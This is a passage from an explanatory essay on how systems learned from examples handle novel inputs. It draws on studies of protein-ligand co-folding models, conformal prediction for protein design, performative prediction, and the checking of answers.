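If no mentor is available, a system that declines an input learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a system that can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be hugely negative. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs get further from that one.

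They prove that caution isn't enough if every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each at a distance of 1,000 from it. In one world, acting always earns 1. In the other, it earns 1 minus the distance, or −999. The system can't tell which world it is in without acting, but acting even once loses 999 in the second world, and never acting forgoes a total of 1,000 in the first.

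Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does better if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. It acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops acting in any part of that region where there is already evidence of harm. Its average shortfall per input approaches zero, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is mainly useful when there are few.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, as Waymo's stalled cars showed during the San Francisco power cut. Requests for help can also arrive all at once, as they did then. A system that requests help with 1% of its inputs on average may need help with far more on a day when many inputs are unusual.

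The harm from declining may also fall mostly on certain people. A medical system that learned from one kind of patient will tend to decline others, who then wait longer or get no result. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unequal refusal rates can do harm, and say that collecting more varied examples is sometimes better.

### Are answers on request still examples?

When a mentor answers a system's request for help, the system gets another example of an input paired with the desired output. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor shows which action to take without explaining it. The task is therefore still specified only by examples in the strict sense, though the designer has to add the instruction to ask when unsure. Like a range check, that instruction can be a few lines of code.

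A system that asks for labels during use can choose its own examples, picking inputs on which the rules that fit its examples so far disagree, so its designer doesn't have to guess in advance which cases will matter. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on when an AI system should predict a person's answers and when it should ask for them, warns that systems that choose their own questions may ask "weird" ones that provide little information. The systems described here avoid this because they ask only about inputs they have received.

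However, Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about human models may apply again. A system that learns from thousands of a mentor's answers learns to predict that mentor, including any mistakes. This hardly matters when the answers are about the colours of emeralds, but a system trained on answers about transit plans would learn which plans the mentor finds convincing.

The mentor also has to know the answer. A jeweller can see that a stone found in September is green, even if every example was found before June. But a transit planner who gets a request about an unfamiliar kind of city may be no better than the system at picking the best plan.

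## Does useful work require novel inputs?

A system's inputs are easiest to keep close to its examples when the user wants more of the same. Researchers often want something different, such as a drug for a protein that no existing drug affects. This is a problem for the bounded-deployment reply, because science and engineering otherwise look like good places to use a restricted system. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, name theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) as complex tasks that one could specify without reference to people. Drug research provides unusually good evidence on this problem, because researchers have measured how accuracy changes as inputs become less like the examples.

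### How ligands bind to proteins

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know where a small molecule, or ligand, will sit on the protein and in what position (its "pose"). Co-folding models predict this from the protein's sequence of amino acids and the ligand's chemical formula. They learn mostly from structures measured in laboratories and stored in the public Protein Data Bank, so they come close to being specified only by examples.

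In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark they first released in 2025. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems that became public after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for all four models. For each system, they looked for the most similar one in the training data. They scored similarity by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that lines up with a known pocket by the overlap between the two ligands in shape and chemical features. An 80% pocket match and a 50% ligand overlap give a score of 40 out of 100.

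All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. They usually found the right pocket and predicted its shape well, so the main difficulty was an unfamiliar pose in a familiar pocket. A conventional physics-based program, given the true shape of the protein, did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar cases weren't inherently harder. Copying the pose from the most similar known complex gave results close to AlphaFold 3's for the more familiar systems. The researchers conclude that the models largely memorise poses.

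More training data didn't fix this. Boltz-2, a later model, was trained on over 25,000 additional Protein Data Bank entries. That made more of the test systems familiar, but Boltz-2 was not noticeably better than Boltz-1 on the unfamiliar ones. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, which compared a wider range of methods, also found that co-folding models generally beat older ones but had trouble with new poses.

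About 75% of the ligands in Škrinjar and colleagues' benchmark scored above 50 for similarity, so much of what laboratories publish is fairly close to what they published before. This supports the bounded-deployment reply, because a user whose work resembled this mix could be right most of the time with a model that mainly memorises. But Škrinjar and colleagues point out that novel molecules and pockets matter a great deal in drug discovery, so the remaining 25% may include many of the cases people most want to solve.

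### Altered binding sites

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed proteins so that their ligands should no longer bind normally. They altered the amino acids that touch the ligand in three ways:

- They replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ligand in place.
- They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
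- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes with each kind of change. For the unaltered proteins, 78% of its confident predictions put the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). After the changes, between 42% and 52% of the confident predictions did.

To check what should have happened, the researchers ran physics simulations of CDK2, a human protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. ATP was in its binding site 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% after the glycine change, and 0% after either of the others. So a model may not be far wrong if it leaves ATP in place after the glycine change, but it is far wrong if it leaves ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine.

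Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models also receive a list of related proteins, and a search for relatives will probably return the same list after a few amino acids have changed. A rule such as "put the ligand where this family of proteins normally holds it" would give the same predictions as the physics on nearly all the examples. The rule is grue-like because it departs from the physics when the binding site is disrupted.

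A defender of the reply could fairly say that nobody needs to know how ATP binds to a pocket full of phenylalanine, but the same behaviour can cause mistakes on realistic inputs. In one of Škrinjar and colleagues' cases, all four models gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness, although the input specified the right one, perhaps because they were imitating the closest training example. A chemist who makes a small change to a known drug wants to know whether the change matters, and a model that repeats the old pose is least useful when the change does matter.

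### Newer models

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE in February. IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the Runs N' Poses systems with similarity scores below 20. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls such molecules "the really hard problem" and says the company must have done something quite new.

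The company hasn't explained how IsoDDE works. If it learned from private structures, some of the test systems may be similar to those structures but unlike the public examples. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda says outsiders don't know how much private data contributed, while Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that it was essential. So IsoDDE is good evidence that models can do much better on unfamiliar complexes, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from a better rule or from more examples.

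Publicly available models haven't caught up. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four models on 90 ligands with similarity below 20. AlphaFold 3 got 26 right, ESMFold2 25, Protenix 19 and OpenDDE 14. The paper's own method, SoupFold, raised ESMFold2's score to 26, Protenix's to 23 and OpenDDE's to 22.

OpenDDE's low score is surprising because the model does very well on a different kind of novel input. According to *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), it correctly predicted 66.4% of a set of newly published contacts between antibodies and their targets, compared with 51.0% for the next best model. So a designer can't assume that a model that handles one kind of novel input will handle another.

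*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for both sides of this question. It tested predictions against unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 predicted about 70% of 489 poses correctly and Boltz-2 predicted 53%, compared with 40% for docking, the conventional physics-based method. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands chemically unlike any in its training data as on the others.

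This seems to conflict with Runs N' Poses, but the two studies measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared poses within pockets. All the Mac1 ligands bind in one well-studied pocket, and up to 326 Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoff. Ligands with different chemical structures may well bind there in similar poses. AlphaFold 3 missed all 20 cases in which a loop of the protein swings open, so it was less reliable when the pocket changed.

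The second part of the study was about finding new drugs instead of improving known ones. For three other proteins, laboratories had already tested hundreds of varied molecules that docking had suggested. The table shows how often each method would rank a randomly chosen binding molecule above a randomly chosen non-binding one. Guessing would score 50%.

| | σ2 receptor | AmpC | Dopamine D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
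| Docking | 78.8% | 76.5% | about 71% |
| Boltz-2 | 83.8% | 68.1% | about 71% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 56.1% | 60.5% | 46.4% |

The comparison may favour docking, which was used to choose the molecules, and AlphaFold 3's confidence score isn't meant to measure binding strength. Still, co-folding had little or no advantage here, and docking is about 10,000 times faster. Kim and colleagues suggest using docking to discover new kinds of ligand and co-folding to improve them. Improving ligands is a large part of drug development, and it is a bounded job because it stays with one protein and a few families of molecules.

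### Searching for the best design

So far a person has chosen the inputs. If a program instead searches for the design with the highest predicted score, it can favour designs whose scores are overestimated, so errors that are rare among all designs can become common among the ones it selects.

Suppose a protein's true brightness can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A learned rule scores 99% of proteins correctly, but gives the other 1% a score of 150 whatever their true brightness. Suppose also that a program uses the rule to score 1,000 random proteins and returns the one with the highest score. About ten of them will get the false score of 150, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000. So the program almost always returns a protein that the rule has scored wrongly, even though the rule is wrong about only 1% of proteins. The returned protein's true brightness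 is 50 on average, no better than a random choice, although the best of the thousand almost certainly exceeds 99.

The errors matter because the scores are too high. If the rule gave those proteins a score of 0, the search would pass over them and lose very little. The proteins with false high scores make up 1% of the example distribution but nearly all of the designs that anyone acts on, so the weight ratio is about 0.01. Testing the rule on 300 random proteins would correctly suggest an error rate of about 1%, but it would give almost no information about the protein that the search returns.

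Ordinary noise does less damage. If true quality and the rule's error each follow a standard bell curve, the highest of 1,000 predicted scores is about 4.6 on average, and the true quality of that candidate is about half that, 2.3. The search still finds something far better than average.

### Correcting for the search

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this kind of change "feedback covariate shift". As in any covariate shift, the right answer to each input stays the same, but here the rule learned from the examples influences which inputs come next. Their method gives a range of plausible values for a new design. It builds on conformal prediction, which works as follows for a 90% range:

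1. Take a possible value y for the new protein's brightness, and add the protein to the n examples as if somebody had measured y.
2. For each of the n + 1 proteins, train a model on the others and record how far its prediction is from that protein's value.
3. Keep y in the range unless the new protein's error is among the largest 10%.

If the new protein comes from the same distribution as the examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank, so the range contains the true value at least 90% of the time. A designed protein isn't a typical draw, so Fannjiang and colleagues give each error a weight proportional to

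v(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) is the probability that the search would propose x, and p(x) is the probability that x would appear among the examples. Because q depends on the data, the method recalculates it each time it leaves out a different protein in step 2. The designer chose the search procedure and often knows how the examples were sampled, so both probabilities may be available.

The 90% guarantee then holds for any prediction method and any number of examples, but only on average over many designs. It also assumes that the search proposes only inputs that could have appeared among the examples, so it covers rare inputs but not new kinds of input.

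Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 2^13 = 8,192 combinations, so the right answer for any design was known. The team trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 random combinations, then chose a design with probability proportional to

e^(λ × predicted brightness)

A higher λ makes the search favour proteins with higher predicted brightness more strongly. When λ is 0, every protein is equally likely. When λ is 4, a protein with a predicted brightness of 1.5 is about 55 times as likely as one at 0.5, and when λ is 6, it is about 400 times as likely.

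For blue fluorescence, the ranges contained the true value close to 90% of the time, and never more than 92.4%. With λ at 4 or more, many designs had a brightness of about 1.5, while most of the original proteins were below 0.5. But the ranges widened as λ rose, and with 96 examples and λ at 4, many covered every brightness in the data set, which made them useless.

A second test used a neural network and over eight million variants of a virus shell that can carry gene therapies. At the most aggressive setting, more than 17% of the designs had infinitely wide prediction ranges. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest a moderate setting, which still produced designs better than the training sequences, with acceptable uncertainty. Their correction lets the designer see how far the search can go before the predictions stop being informative, but it doesn't make the learned rule better on novel inputs.

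### When use changes later inputs

In protein design, the system influences which proteins people consider but can't change how bright a given protein is. Predictions about people can also change the outcome being predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

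Their coin-flip example shows what happens if the bank keeps retraining its model. Let x be 1 for riskier borrowers and −1 for safer ones. The model predicts a default rate of ½ + θx, and the true rate is

½ + μx + εθx

where ε measures how much the prediction affects the outcome. Take μ and ε both as 0.2, which is unrealistically large for real loans. A model trained before the bank starts using predictions has θ = 0.2, so it predicts that 70% of riskier borrowers will default. Once the bank acts on this, 74% do. After retraining, the model predicts 74% and the true rate rises to 74.8%. Both figures settle at 75%, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this "performatively stable".

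But another model has a lower average squared error. With θ = ⅓, it overstates the default rate for riskier borrowers, predicting 83.3% when the true rate is 76.7%. It also pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A bank that cared only about prediction error would therefore have a reason to cause more defaults among its riskier customers.

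Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function meets certain conditions and the distribution doesn't react too strongly to the model. Otherwise it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to any learner that updates as data arrives and whose average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks to zero. But retraining can also converge to an inaccurate model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where it converges to the model with the highest error, counting the model's own effects on the distribution.

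The difficulty for the bounded-deployment reply is that the deployment distribution depends partly on which rule the designer picks. The designer therefore can't work out the distribution first and then pick a rule that suits it, and using the system may push the inputs towards a switching condition that they would otherwise never have met.

A policy can also make a predictive rule inaccurate, as in Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's example of nicotine-stained clothes. Suppose 20% of people smoke and have stained clothes, 15% of smokers get lung cancer, and 1% of other people do. A rule that assigns a 15% risk to people with stained clothes and a 1% risk to everyone else correctly predicts an overall rate of 3.8%. If everyone then has to wash their clothes, the rule predicts 1% for the whole population, but the rate is still 3.8%.

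Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prefer a theory of causes as the remedy, but this also has limits. Methods for inferring causes from data favour theories with fewer causes. In some standard settings these methods eventually reach the truth, but no number of observations set in advance is guaranteed to be enough.

### Bounded tasks that are worth doing

A lot of valuable work avoids these problems. A company converting 200,000 old invoices to a new format already has every input. It wants the job done quickly and cheaply, and wouldn't benefit from an invoice unlike all the others.

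Repeated measurement can also produce discoveries from ordinary inputs. A laboratory that measures the brightness of all 8,192 protein variants may find one that is brighter than either parent, even though each measurement is routine. The instrument has to remain accurate at the top of its range, where the most interesting results are, but it doesn't have to predict which variant will be brightest.

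A controller's actions affect its next inputs, which complicates control even within fixed ranges. If engineers can prove that the controller behaves correctly in every permitted state, as they have for some small controllers, it doesn't matter which of those states it reaches. They also have to show that it can't leave the permitted range, or give it a safe way to stop if it does.

### Checking each answer

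In some tasks the inputs are novel, but people can check each answer by a separate method. If a system proposes a proof of a theorem unlike any in its training data, a proof checker can check each step. If a system proposes the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to see whether they are right. In such cases the learned rule can be grue-like without doing much harm, because its mistakes are easy to catch.

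Drug researchers use a slower version of this. In the search for molecules that bind to the σ2 receptor, a program docked 490 million candidates and a laboratory tested 506. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, only 40–50% of even the top-ranked molecules bound to the receptor. That error rate would be far too high for converting invoices, but in a drug search a failed molecule wastes only the time and money spent making and testing it.

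Easier checks are less conclusive. AlphaFold 3's confidence in a Mac1 pose was a fairly good guide to whether the pose was right, and *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examines another possible guide, agreement between predicted structures. But neither is independent of the model, and Masters and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 repeated poses with high confidence in pockets where it should have predicted something different.

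When a system searches through many candidates, an imperfect check can also pass more bad ones than good ones. Suppose a system proposes 100,000 designs, of which 100 work, and a test passes all the good ones but also 1% of the bad ones. Then 1,099 designs pass, and only about one in eleven works. If a second test had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 110 designs would pass both, including the 100 that work. If both tests missed the same faults, the second would not remove any of the remaining bad designs.

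Kumar and Garrabrant describe a related problem with debugging. If designers reject flawed outputs and revise the system until its outputs pass, the process favours flawed outputs that pass the check. They think this pressure is weaker than inside a system that models its human judges, but still present.

They also say it isn't obvious how to get from solving a task like theorem proving to a better future. Somebody still has to decide which theorems or products are worth having, and many of the things people want are harder to check than a proof. Their transit planners could test a proposed network on simulated passengers, but the simulation would need assumptions about how people travel, and the city might not discover that those assumptions were wrong until it had built the network.
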